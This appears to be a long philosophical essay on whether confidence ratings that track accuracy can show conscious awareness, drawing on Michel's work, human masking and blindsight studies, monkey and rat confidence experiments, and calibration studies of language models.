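Suppose someone adds confidence ratings to Micher's word task and finds that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even about animal names they say they did not see at all. One reader might conclude that people can use unconscious information to evaluate their answers, and another that they had seen the names after all. Both readers would accept the ratings and the accuracy figures but disagree about what must be true before a link between confidence and accuracy can be used to infer anything about awareness.

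### Four conditions

Michel imagines a world in which metacognitive scores are a perfect guide to awareness. When people there rate their confidence, they use all of their conscious evidence and none of their unconscious evidence. An M-ratio of 0.7 (meta-d′ is 70 per cent of d′) would then show that conscious perception accounted for 70 per cent of a person's sensitivity. Four conditions would make this possible.

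| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Consciousness-selectivity** | People evaluate their decisions less well when the sensory information is unconscious. | The score has no bearing on consciousness. |
| **Optimal metacognition** | People evaluate their decisions perfectly when the information is conscious. | The score drops for some other reason, such as unsteady thresholds, and researchers mistake this for unconscious perception. |
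| **No overflow** | People can use everything they experience when they rate their confidence. | Someone experiences the stripes, cannot use the experience in her rating, and counts as unconscious of them. |
| **No hallucination** | The sensory activity behind a false alarm is never conscious. | Someone vividly sees stripes that are not there and is confident and wrong. Her score falls although she perceived nothing unconsciously. |

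Michel accepts that the assumptions of optimal metacognition and no hallucination are false, and he regards overflow as an open question. He therefore expects metacognitive scores to be rather inaccurate, but he argues that they can still be valid.

A procedure is valid if it measures what researchers want it to measure, and accurate to the extent that its results match the true values. A thermometer that always reads 14 degrees too high is a valid but inaccurate measure of temperature, and it is not a valid measure of national income. Validity depends on consciousness-selectivity, while the other three conditions affect only accuracy.

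Comparing two rooms cancels out a thermometer's constant error of 14 degrees, but the errors in metacognitive scores are not constant. Cautious ratings lower the M-ratio, and people are probably more cautious when they see little. The error may therefore differ between the conditions that researchers want to compare.

Michel requires only that a procedure be accurate enough, meaning that a more accurate one would have given the same result. Galileo's telescope was poor by modern standards, but he would have found craters on the Moon with a better one too. Later astronomers confirmed this with better telescopes. Nobody has a better instrument for measuring awareness, so researchers have to deal with the possible sources of error one at a time.

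Michel gives Latin names to three ways researchers can deal with causes of poor self-evaluation besides a lack of awareness. They can remove such a cause (*ceteris absentibus*), make it equal across conditions (*ceteris paribus*), or show that it is too small to matter (*ceteris neglectis*). For example, asking for the answer and the confidence rating in a single response gives people less time to forget what they saw.

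It is hard to make other causes equal. Michel cites a 2019 experiment by Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev, who found that reducing the noise in the sensory evidence lowered metacognitive efficiency. Suppose that people add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 when they rate their confidence. If the sensory noise has a standard deviation of 1, the total rises by 12 per cent, to 1.12, but if the sensory noise is 0.5, the total rises by 41 per cent, to 0.71. Two conditions with the same fault in self-evaluation can therefore produce different M-ratios.

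### When confidence uses less than the decision

Imagine a person with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.6. She is right on 69 per cent of trials. With a moderately strict threshold for confidence, she might be right on 78 per cent of her confident trials and 65 per cent of the others. For an ideal self-evaluator, the figures would be 82 and 61 per cent. There are several possible explanations for the difference. One is that she was unconscious of part of the evidence, as someone who accepts inference (a), from poor tracking to unconscious information, might say.

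| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence was unconscious. | Show her gratings in plain view, with tilts so similar that she is still right only 69 per cent of the time. Her score should rise. |
| Her thresholds for confidence vary from trial to trial. | Use the same plainly visible gratings. Her score should stay low. |
| Her evidence fades before she rates her confidence. | Ask for the answer and the rating in one response. |
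| She saves high ratings for very strong evidence. | Compare conditions in which she gives high ratings equally often. |
| She rates some trials carelessly. | Add a few obvious stimuli, score them separately and see whether she rates them sensibly. |
| She sometimes has a vivid experience of the wrong tilt. | Check whether she has become more confident in her errors. |
| She experiences the tilt but cannot use the experience in her rating. | No rating or response can test this directly. Researchers can avoid stimuli outside the focus of attention, where it seems most likely. |
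| The low score is due to chance. | Run more trials. |

Carelessness alone could produce this score. If she used all her evidence on 62 per cent of trials and rated the rest at random, keeping her usual proportion of high ratings, her meta-d′ would be about 0.6.

Michel suggests a way to tell hallucination from unconscious perception. Unconscious perception should mainly make people less confident in correct answers, whereas hallucination should make them more confident in errors. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 might be confident in 45 per cent of her correct answers and 22 per cent of her errors. Her meta-d′ would fall to 0.6 if she were confident in only 35 per cent of her correct answers, or if she were instead confident in 30 per cent of her errors.

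The test works only if the person's overall caution stays the same. Unsteady thresholds make people less confident in correct answers and more confident in errors. If she also became more cautious, both rates would fall and could reach 35 and 22 per cent, the same result as if she had perceived something unconsciously.

Inference (a) is therefore safe only when the experimenter has excluded every other cause of a low score. Comparing matched conditions can exclude several causes at once, because any fault that affects both scores equally cancels out. This makes the comparison of GY's bets in his blind and normal fields better evidence than a low score in one condition.

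### When confidence keeps up on unseen trials

If meta-d′ equals d′ on trials where a person says she saw nothing, her metacognition may be unconscious. The obvious alternative is that she saw something but was cautious about saying "seen". An experimenter could test this by changing how readily she says "seen".

The change can be large. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (Fahrenfort and colleagues) used simulations and brain recordings to study what happens when researchers sort trials by these reports. In the simulations, a cautious criterion made the measured effects larger than a liberal one did. The earlier example of an observer with a d′ of 1 shows why. If she says "unseen" whenever her evidence lies within 1 of her criterion, she is right on 61 per cent of her unseen trials. If the experimenter rewards her for saying "seen" and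 she narrows that range to 0.3, she is right on only 54 per cent.

If her confidence stopped tracking her accuracy on the remaining unseen trials, caution might have explained the original result. But the reward might also have led her to say "seen" about gratings she had not experienced, a problem the two-interval comparisons avoid.

Confidence may also track accuracy because of evidence that arrives after the answer. Having participants give the answer and the rating in a single response would test this. Participants may also rely on cues from their own behaviour, such as how quickly or easily they pressed the key. An experimenter can check whether confidence still tracks accuracy among trials with similar response times. Asking participants whether they had a hunch about the tilt would help show whether a conscious feeling guided their ratings.

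Even an exact match between meta-d′ and d′ does not prove that the ratings and the answers used the same evidence, because an extra cue may have raised meta-d′ by as much as unsteady thresholds lowered it. This also weakens Michel's argument that gut feelings and knowledge of one's own attention must have little influence, since otherwise meta-d′ would reach or exceed d′ more often than it does. These cues could raise meta-d′ considerably and still leave it below d′ if other faults lowered it more.

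Suppose the experimenter rules out all of these explanations, and the person's confidence tracks her accuracy even though she says she is unaware of the information behind it. A defender of inference (b), from good tracking to conscious information, can still insist that she must have been conscious of it. But that assumes metacognition can never use unconscious information, which is what the experiment was supposed to test. Better controls cannot resolve the disagreement if the defender treats every success as proof of consciousness.

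The graded version of consciousness-selectivity supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose people evaluate themselves this well in 60 per cent of conditions where the information is conscious and 20 per cent where it is unconscious. Good self-evaluation then triples the odds that the information was conscious. A prior probability of 50 per cent would rise to 75 per cent, but if heavy masking and firm denials had already reduced the probability to 10 per cent, it would rise only to 25 per cent. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the example shows that whether a given score makes awareness likely depends on how likely awareness already was in that experiment.

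### Does unconscious perception justify belief?

Michel's philosophical argument for consciousness-selectivity starts from what justifies a belief. Consciously seeing a square justifies the belief that a square is there. Many philosophers hold that unconscious perception provides less justification, or none. Declan Smithies, for example, argues that whatever justifies a belief must be available to introspection. If confidence depends on justification, and justification depends on consciousness, confidence should differ between conscious and unconscious perception.

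Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn (2018), in *Unconscious Perceptual Justification*, reject the link between justification and consciousness. In the example of the person who feels watched, they think that unconsciously seeing the face both caused and justified her belief. Otherwise, they say, the belief would be no more rational than one caused by a bump on the head.

They also describe P.S., a patient whose brain damage left her with no conscious vision of the left side of objects. In 1988 Marshall and Halligan showed her pairs of houses that were identical except for flames on the left side of one. She found it silly to be asked which she would prefer to live in, because the houses looked the same to her. When pressed, she chose the house without flames 75 to 80 per cent of the time. Berger and his co-authors take this as a sign that unconscious perception can provide reasons for a choice.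 Smithies does not share their intuition, and Phillips doubts that P.S. was unconscious of the flames.

Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn pose a dilemma for the view that only conscious states can justify beliefs. If a state is conscious because of its causal role in the mind, current theories do not explain why justification requires that role. If consciousness is something other than a causal role, it is mysterious why justification should require consciousness. Michel tends to agree with them about the person who feels watched. He notes that his argument would still work if unconscious perception provided some justification, but less than conscious perception does.

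The weakest step is the assumption that confidence follows justification. Large print can raise people's confidence in their memory without giving them good grounds for it. P.S. may be an example of the reverse. If Berger and his co-authors are right, she had good grounds for her choice even though she saw no difference between the houses. That would count against the argument from justification, but consciousness-selectivity predicts it.

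The example of feeling watched would be a problem for consciousness-selectivity if such feelings were reliable. The anecdote leaves out the times when people feel watched and nobody is looking. People may also attract attention by suddenly looking up. So the example shows how unconscious perception could produce a confident belief, but it gives little reason to think that this confidence tracks accuracy.

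### Do visibility and confidence ratings share a system?

Michel's other argument draws on evidence about the brain. He thinks that whatever system produces visibility reports must treat conscious and unconscious sensory activity differently, or the reports would be useless. Since studies link both visibility and confidence ratings to the prefrontal cortex, he infers that the system behind confidence ratings probably does the same.

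This gives the premise some support, but a system can treat two inputs differently and still use both. The system that produces visibility reports might receive unconscious activity, produce the report "unseen", and then use the same activity to estimate whether the answer was right. Michel's argument does not rule this out, because he allows that the visibility system may take unconscious activity as input.

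Rausch and Zehetleitner's results also suggest that visibility and confidence ratings draw on different mixtures of information. If one system produces both ratings, it must produce them in different ways, so findings about visibility ratings may not apply to confidence ratings.

Morales and Lau suggest why consciousness might improve self-evaluation. They build on Rosenthal's idea of a quality space, a map on which two perceptions are closer together the harder they are to tell apart. The digit 5 is close to 3 on this map and far from 1, so someone who thinks she saw a 5 should be more confident if the only alternative was a 1 than if it was a 3. Morales and Lau propose that consciously seeing a digit involves grasping its position on the map, and that a person can use this position directly to judge how confident to be.

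The proposal explains how consciousness could help, but it does not show that unconscious perception lacks the same information. The visual system must distinguish 5s from 3s before anyone can have different experiences of them, and the discriminations the map describes need not be conscious. Rosenthal also doubts that people's awareness of what they see includes the precise positions. Morales and Lau themselves do not claim that consciousness is necessary or sufficient for metacognition.

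### Can researchers check the premise independently?

To test whether people evaluate unconscious information less well than conscious information, an experimenter must first know which information is unconscious. If she uses confidence to decide, she assumes what she wants to test. If she uses visibility reports, she has to trust people when they say they didn't see something. If she treats everything people can discriminate as conscious, she has no unconscious perception left to study.

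This is an example of the problem of coordination, Michel's term in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* for the problem of knowing whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, by Bayne, Seth and colleagues, also treats validation as a fundamental challenge for tests of consciousness. Elizabeth Irvine and other sceptics argue that researchers have no independent standard for checking introspective reports.

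Michel replies in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that one imperfect measure can help correct another. Scientists first checked thermoscopes, the forerunners of thermometers, against people's sensations of hot and cold. They knew these sensations could mislead. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Thermoscopes agreed with sensation in ordinary cases and avoided the contradiction in this one, so scientists had reason to prefer them.

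Michel thinks two plausible principles can play a similar role for consciousness: the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, and they can usually tell whether they are conscious of it. Any good measure should agree with accuracy when a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen. In blindsight, patients deny seeing although their accuracy remains high, and Michel trusts their denials more than their accuracy.

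McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees that calibration is possible but finds this defence incomplete. The two hands give conflicting evidence about the same bucket, whereas blindsight patients consistently deny seeing. McKilliam also raises a "primacy worry" that we may connect accuracy with consciousness only because we have found through introspection that they go together in our own case. If so, it is unclear how accuracy could ever overrule introspection.

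His solution is to look for a pattern in nature that explains many kinds of evidence together, use it to identify the measurements that do not fit, and revise the explanation as new results come in. This seems the right approach, but it requires a wide range of evidence. Confidence, visibility reports and accuracy agree in easy cases, so those cases cannot show which to trust when they disagree.

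Michel's own principle that people can usually tell what they are conscious of also poses a problem for inference (b). If a person says she saw nothing but her confidence still tracks her accuracy, the principle is a reason to believe her. It therefore supports unconscious metacognition, unless there is reason to think she was too cautious about reporting what she saw. Anyone who accepts such denials from people with blindsight also needs a reason to doubt them in the digit experiments.

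Blindsight may be the best available test of consciousness-selectivity. Michel points out that the evidence that GY, a blindsight patient, lacked awareness does not come from confidence ratings, so GY's bets can test the premise without assuming it. GY bet less well in his blind field, which supports the graded version of the premise. The test still assumes that he did not see the targets, which Phillips denies.

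Another way to check a procedure is to model it with and without a suspected fault and see which version predicts the actual results. This can show how much of a low score comes from unsteady thresholds or late evidence. But the models of confidence contain no term for consciousness, so a good fit alone cannot establish that unconscious information was responsible for the rest of the shortfall.

### Should researchers match performance?

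Michel and Lau argue that a fair comparison requires equal performance in the conscious and unconscious conditions. Otherwise people may judge their own performance more accurately in the conscious condition simply because they have a stronger signal. Michel (2025) makes the same complaint about research on other abilities that supposedly require consciousness. In his view, many experiments show only that people do worse with degraded signals.

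In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) objects that matching performance might remove part of what researchers want to study. By analogy, someone who wants to know whether height helps in basketball should not compare only people with equally long bones, because bone length is part of height. Michel and Lau had replied that accuracy and consciousness can vary separately, as in blindsight. Schwitzgebel answers that height can also vary without bone length, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night. Comparing the same players at both times would keep bone length constant, but it would miss most of the effect of height and introduce time of day as a confound.

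The objection matters most if global workspace theory is true. The theory equates consciousness with global availability, so if conscious information is available for telling stimuli apart, among other uses, the ability to tell them apart is part of being conscious of them. Schwitzgebel does not claim the theory is true, but he thinks Michel and Lau cannot use a method that depends on the theory being false as evidence against it.

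In the discussion of Schwitzgebel's post, Michel compared the usual experiments to giving people glasses that blur everything until they can hardly see. Any ability that depends on sight would suffer, but this would not show that the ability requires consciousness. At a minimum, he wants the unconscious condition to include vision good enough to be useful. Schwitzgebel agreed with almost all of this, and they disagree mainly about whether to match performance exactly.

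Michel added that the gaps between accuracy and consciousness are much larger than the one between height and bone length, and Lau noted that blindsight patients can be right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. David Chalmers replied that such gaps do not rule out all the relevant causal models. For example, a strong signal might typically make someone conscious of a stimulus, and being conscious of it might then make an ability possible. Signal strength would then be an earlier step in the same process rather than a rival explanation.

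The M-ratio raises the same issue because it divides meta-d′ by d′. Suppose meta-d′ is 1.6 and d′ is 2 when people see the stimulus clearly, and these fall to 0.8 and 1 when they see it poorly. The M-ratio is 0.8 in both conditions. Michel and Lau would say that the ratio correctly removes the effect of a stronger signal. If Schwitzgebel's worry is justified, the ratio may also remove an effect of awareness.

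A difference that survives matching is therefore more informative than the absence of one. GY's bets are an example, as Michel pointed out in the discussion. But the experimenters matched his performance in the two visual fields by using different contrasts, so contrast became a new difference between the conditions, like the time of day in Schwitzgebel's example.

### What theories of consciousness imply

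Researchers can reject the inference from good tracking to awareness, or from poor tracking to unawareness, because of their theory of consciousness. Ned Block thinks people may experience more than they can access. In experiments on brief memory, people often say they clearly saw every item in a display, although they can recall only some. If they are right, they may have experienced an item without being able to use the experience in a confidence rating, so poor tracking would not show that the information was unconscious.

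Michel replies that this would be a problem for every measure that depends on people's responses. He also thinks we need good reasons to believe that people often fail to notice their own experiences. Engineers who design computer screens, for instance, rely on people being right when they say they see no flicker. He advises researchers not to use subjective reports when people's attention is elsewhere and overflow is more plausible. This advice is reasonable, but it limits inference (a) to stimuli that people were attending to.

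Michel denies that higher-order theories require a link between consciousness and confidence, although they tie consciousness to awareness of one's own mental states. A report such as "I saw the stripes" seems to express that awareness more directly than a confidence rating does, and Rosenthal, a higher-order theorist, prefers such reports. The awareness could also be mistaken. If someone's visual system registers a left tilt but she is aware of herself as seeing a right tilt, she may be confident and wrong, in which case her confidence would reflect her experience but not her accuracy.

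If Charles and Dehaene's two-mechanism account is correct, the statistical mechanism can produce above-chance tracking without awareness, but near-perfect detection of one's own mistakes is good evidence that the person saw the stimulus. The earlier brain-wave results do not clearly distinguish two mechanisms from one graded mechanism, so it is hard to say where the boundary between these cases should lie.

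In *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, Shea and Frith (2016) draw a related distinction between automatic and explicit confidence. In what they call "type 0 cognition", people automatically process information that is not conscious. For example, when a target moves while people are reaching for it, they can correct their reach before they are likely to have become aware of the change. An automatic process can use the noise in a signal as a measure of confidence, and so give more weight to reliable information, without the person having any opinion about whether she is right.

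This could explain why neuroscientists find brain signals of confidence that predict accuracy very well, while people's spoken or written ratings usually predict it only moderately well. Shea and Frith suggest that people base these explicit ratings on conscious cues, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and conclude that the ratings depend on deliberate processing of conscious information.

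Shea and Frith's evidence for a strict limit is Vlassova's disputed finding about hidden motion. Their general view of consciousness suggests a more modest claim, that consciousness might make it easier for people to evaluate their decisions without being required for it. They compare consciousness to arranging books by subject and author, which makes a book easier to find but isn't necessary for finding it.

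The distinction means that researchers should not treat every confidence signal in the brain as a sign of awareness. But relying on explicit ratings would not make inference (b) safe, because the conscious feeling behind a deliberate rating could still come from unconscious evidence.

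## Does confidence in animals or machines show awareness?

Animals cannot give the spoken or written ratings that Shea and Frith call explicit confidence. Experimenters instead let an animal turn down a gamble on its own answer, or measure how long it will wait for a reward that may never come. Morales and Lau point out that animals can learn such tasks without verbal instructions. But experimenters cannot ask an animal whether it saw the stimulus, so they have no visibility report to compare with its bets.

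### A small, certain reward

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two rhesus monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The dots moved for 100 to 900 milliseconds, and the experimenters varied how many of them moved together. After a delay, the monkey looked at one of two targets to give its answer. It got a drink for a correct answer and a brief time-out for a mistake. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the motion had ended. The monkey could choose this target instead and receive about 80 per cent of the full reward, regardless of which way the dots had moved.

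The monkeys chose the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief, which they could have done simply by learning that weak motion less often led to a reward. But when they turned the sure reward down, they were more accurate than on trials where it was never offered, at almost every strength and duration of motion.

The earlier observer with a d′ of 1 shows why that result matters. Without a sure reward, she is right on 69 per cent of trials. If the sure reward is worth 80 per cent of a win, she should gamble only when her answer is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. She will then gamble on 22 per cent of trials and win 86 per cent of those gambles. If she decided when to gamble by the difficulty of the display, which is the same on all these trials, she would win only 69 per cent of her gambles.

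The monkeys showed the same pattern when the experimenters repeated identical displays, so their choices must have depended partly on how the evidence varied inside their brains. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, a later study of two monkeys, found the same gain in accuracy. It argues that the sure bet measures a prediction of accuracy rather than trial difficulty or lapses of attention.

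Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex. These neurons became more active as evidence built up for one direction and less active as it built up for the other. When their activity stayed at an intermediate level, the monkey was more likely to choose the sure reward later, although at that point it did not know whether that reward would be offered. The activity varied too little from trial to trial for the intermediate average to be a mixture of high and low trials.

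Kiani and Shadlen concluded that the same neurons represent both a decision and its certainty. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that shortly before a monkey reports its choice, such neurons carry information about whether the choice is correct. They showed that this information could produce the patterns of confidence seen in people.

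### Waiting for a reward

A monkey that chooses the sure reward never reveals which direction it would have picked, so researchers cannot compare its confidence in right and wrong answers, which they need to do to plot a type 2 curve. Waiting tasks solve this problem because the animal answers on every trial, and researchers then measure how long it will wait for a reward.

Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) describes a 2008 experiment by Adam Kepecs, Naoshige Uchida, Hatim Zariwala and Zachary Mainen. Rats smelled a mixture of two odours and indicated which was stronger. They received a reward after a delay if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. When the experimenters lengthened the delay and let the rats give up and start a new trial, the rats gave up more often on uncertain trials.

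Many neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired more after difficult choices. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, note that these neurons also fired differently after right and wrong choices that were equally difficult, before the rats knew the outcome.

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, refined the task with ten rats. The reward for a correct choice arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds, and short delays were the most common. On 10 to 15 per cent of correct trials, the experimenters withheld the reward to see how long the rat would wait.

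A rat should leave when the reward it can expect in the next moment falls below what it could earn by starting again. From this, Lak and colleagues derived the best waiting time:

waiting time = τ × ln[ C / (1 − C) × (1 − kτ) / (kτ) ]

Here C is the probability that the choice was correct, τ describes how the delays are spread (1.5 seconds in this experiment), and k is the average number of rewards per second. If a rat earns a reward every 7.5 seconds on average, it should wait 2.7 seconds when it is 60 per cent sure and 5.4 seconds when it is 90 per cent sure.

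The rats' waiting times matched the model's predictions, including one about mistakes. Suppose a harder mixture gives a d′ of 1 and an easier one gives a d′ of 2. The table shows the average distance of the evidence from the boundary between the two answers, in standard deviations of the noise.

| | Harder mixture | Easier mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **After correct choices** | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| **After errors** | 0.64 | 0.53 |

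If waiting time depends on this distance, rats should wait longer with easier mixtures when they choose correctly, but less long when they choose wrongly. A rat that went only by the mixture's actual difficulty would wait longer with easier mixtures in both cases. The ten rats showed the first pattern, as the model predicts.

When Lak and colleagues temporarily inactivated the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, waiting times no longer reflected confidence properly, but the rats chose as accurately as before. *Confidence and metacognition* (Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues, 2024) includes this among several findings that suggest confidence is more than a by-product of the decision. However, the inactivation might have left the rats' estimates of their accuracy intact and impaired their ability to turn those estimates into waiting times.

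### Does the animal evaluate itself?

These results count against the idea that the animals merely learned which stimuli were difficult, but less strongly against the idea that they learned a response to their own evidence. A monkey could learn to look left when the evidence is strongly leftward, right when it is strongly rightward, and at the sure target when it is in between. It would be more accurate when it gambled, even if it had only three responses to the motion and made no judgement about its own decisions. Likewise, a rat could learn to leave early whenever the smell seemed balanced.

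Kepecs and Mainen accept that the computation behind confidence may be basic. They say estimating confidence takes no more than making the choice does, and think it is probably common throughout the animal kingdom. Kiani and Shadlen also see no need for a separate process that monitors the decision.

Yeung and Summerfield doubt that the evidence available at the moment of choice is enough to explain confidence. People sometimes change their minds after they have started to respond, and in Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys, neural activity during the delay affected whether they chose the sure reward, independently of activity during the motion. But an animal can keep processing a stimulus after it has chosen without forming a judgement about itself.

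A better test is whether an animal can use its confidence in a task where it has not learned to bet. In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace reported that monkeys trained to bet on perceptual judgements went on to bet sensibly on their memory. A rule about dots or smells could not explain this transfer, though a more general rule, such as betting low whenever the evidence is weak, perhaps could.

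Even if the sceptics are right that the animals have learned only to respond to their own evidence, the animals may still have been aware of the dots or the smells. A person can consciously see a faint light and respond to it without thinking about her own accuracy.

Even if the animals do evaluate their decisions, we would need inference (b), from good tracking to conscious information, to conclude that they were conscious of the evidence. That inference is already uncertain in people. Michel's defence of its graded version relies partly on studies of human visibility reports, and nobody knows whether the same link holds in rats.

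Experimenters could learn more from conditions that separate accuracy from awareness in people. For example, they could mask a target so heavily that people deny seeing it but still discriminate it well, then match monkeys' accuracy for masked and unmasked targets. If the monkeys' bets tracked their accuracy less well for masked targets, as GY's did in his blind field, that would be some evidence of a similar difference in awareness. That inference would still depend on how one interprets the human case.

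### A network that predicts its own accuracy

Artificial neural networks can produce much of the same behaviour. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023), Taylor Webb and colleagues trained a network to classify images and to predict whether its classifications were right. The network reproduced several dissociations between confidence and accuracy found in humans, including the positive evidence bias, in which confidence depends too little on evidence against the chosen answer.

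Webb and colleagues attributed these dissociations to the network's training images. A rule that predicts accuracy well for ordinary images can fail on unusual ones, such as those where experimenters strengthen the evidence for both answers at once. If people learn to judge their confidence in a similar way, some of their apparent irrationality may come from applying a normally good rule to unusual laboratory stimuli.

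Another version of the network learned through rewards to opt out of difficult decisions, much as Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys did. The network used a single quantity for both the decision and the confidence in it, as the monkeys' parietal neurons apparently did.

Few people would consider this network conscious. If it is not, neither opting out sensibly nor making human-like errors of confidence is enough to show awareness. The case for awareness in monkeys must then rest mainly on other facts, such as how closely their visual systems resemble ours.

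### How well do language models judge their answers?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can state their confidence in words or numbers, so researchers can score them the way they score people. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) estimated meta-d′ for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and each model completed at least 10,000 trials per task.

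The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90. All were reliably below 1, as most people's are.

As in human studies, the area under the type 2 curve depends on how well the model does the task, so it did not always agree with the M-ratio. DeepSeek had a larger area when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, but its M-ratio was lower. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models monitor themselves or only imitate people who do.

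In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compared more models, using only the area. In March and April 2026, 33 models each answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The areas ranged from 0.498, about chance, for the small model Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the other recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.792, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765 and GPT-5.4 0.649.

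A larger area in a newer model does not always mean better self-evaluation. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.5 both had larger areas than their predecessors, Gemma 3 27B and Claude Opus 4.1, but only Claude had become better at giving lower confidence to its mistakes. Cacioli looked at how each newer model did on questions its predecessor had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B answered 83 per cent of them correctly, but was hardly less confident about the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 35 per cent correctly, but its confidence was about 8 points lower on those it still got wrong.

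How researchers ask for confidence also matters. Twenty of the models had taken another test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and their scores on the two tests were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95 per cent of its correct answers on that test, yet its stated confidence on the exam questions gave an area of 0.769.

A low score can result from a software error, as happened in an earlier version of the Atlas. GPT-oss-120B had an area of only 0.530, but Cacioli then found that the scoring software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it could not find a rating. Without those values, the area was 0.800. Applying inference (a), from poor tracking to unconscious information, to the original score would have meant drawing a conclusion about the model from an error in the software.

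### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

Researchers can also measure a language model's confidence using the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) did this for four small models answering general-knowledge questions and found areas between 0.76 and 0.85. The study did not use the M-ratio, because an open question has no pair of alternatives from which to calculate d′. Applying the formula to such data anyway gives a ratio close to 1 whatever the model does.

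A language model's stated confidence often disagrees with the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures in 30 openly available models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Across classification questions, the average correlation between the two measures was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions tended to give higher confidence ratings, but those ratings matched their accuracy less well.

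Part of this gap comes from how the models use the rating scale, which limits the comparison with a person whose confidence ratings miss some of the information behind her decisions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a study in which over 75 per cent of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better metacognitive efficiency. A model that nearly always answers "90" or "95" can't express small differences in probability, even if those differences affect its ratings.

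*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes training ten open models to predict their accuracy before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.04). After training, a simple readout of their internal activity had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new topics. Some of the improvement may come from using a readout instead of asking the model for a number.

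On questions unlike those in the training data, however, the readout mostly tracked how consistently the model would give the same answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong option a probability of 97 per cent and each of the other three 1 per cent. Its chance of being right is 1 per cent, but its consistency is 0.88 on the scale Yax and colleagues use, where 1 means always giving the same answer. A readout that tracks consistency will therefore give high confidence to the errors the model makes most reliably.

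Consistency is still a useful guide to accuracy when a model is usually right, because most of its consistent answers are then correct. This is one way a system's confidence can track accuracy even if the system can't detect the mistakes it makes consistently.

None of these scores is evidence for or against awareness. The models learned from human writing, in which people often express doubt and certainty, and developers then trained them further on how to answer. That training could make their confidence ratings track accuracy whether or not they are conscious of anything. Ratings that fail to track accuracy don't show a lack of awareness either, because a conscious system could still use a rating scale badly.

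### Monitoring as an indicator of consciousness

Two proposed indicators of consciousness in AI involve metacognition. They come from a list of 14 that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues drew from scientific theories in 2023. The group published an updated account, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, in 2025. The first indicator, taken from higher-order theories, is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. The second is that the system uses this monitoring to form beliefs and choose actions.

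Butlin, Long and colleagues look for these features in how a system works, because a system trained on human behaviour can imitate signs of consciousness. They do not treat any indicator as proof, but consider a system with more of them a better candidate for consciousness, though only if the theories behind them are on the right track. The method also assumes that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny.

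One objection to treating error estimates as metacognitive monitoring is that they are easy to build. Yax and colleagues trained a readout that multiplies each number in the model's final layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. They also made small adjustments to the model, but designed the experiments to run on a single graphics processor. If this were enough for metacognitive monitoring, the indicator would hardly distinguish a conscious system from a weather program that forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain.

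Defenders reply that the theories require a particular kind of monitoring. In Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, for example, the brain must determine whether activity in its sensory areas reflects the outside world, its own imagination or mere noise. It does this automatically, before anyone asks for a confidence rating, and the result shapes what the person takes to be real. A language model that rates its answer to a medical question would not satisfy the indicator, even with an M-ratio of 1, because the rating concerns a fact about medicine and not the source of a perceptual signal.

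This is a good reply to anyone who takes a language model's calibration as a sign of consciousness, but it does not fully answer the worry that the monitoring is too easy to build. An engineer could train a small network to tell a robot's camera images from images the robot had generated itself, and to block the generated ones from influencing the robot's actions. Defenders could add that the robot also needs general beliefs, or a map of how similar its perceptions are to one another. But then most of the evidence for consciousness would come from those features rather than from the monitoring.

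The indicator also matters more if the theory is more likely to be true. Suppose someone gives higher-order theories of this kind a 20 per cent chance of being right, and thinks that a certain robot meets all the requirements of these theories but not those of any other theory. She should then give the robot about a 20 per cent chance of being conscious. If it meets only the requirement for monitoring, her estimate should be lower.
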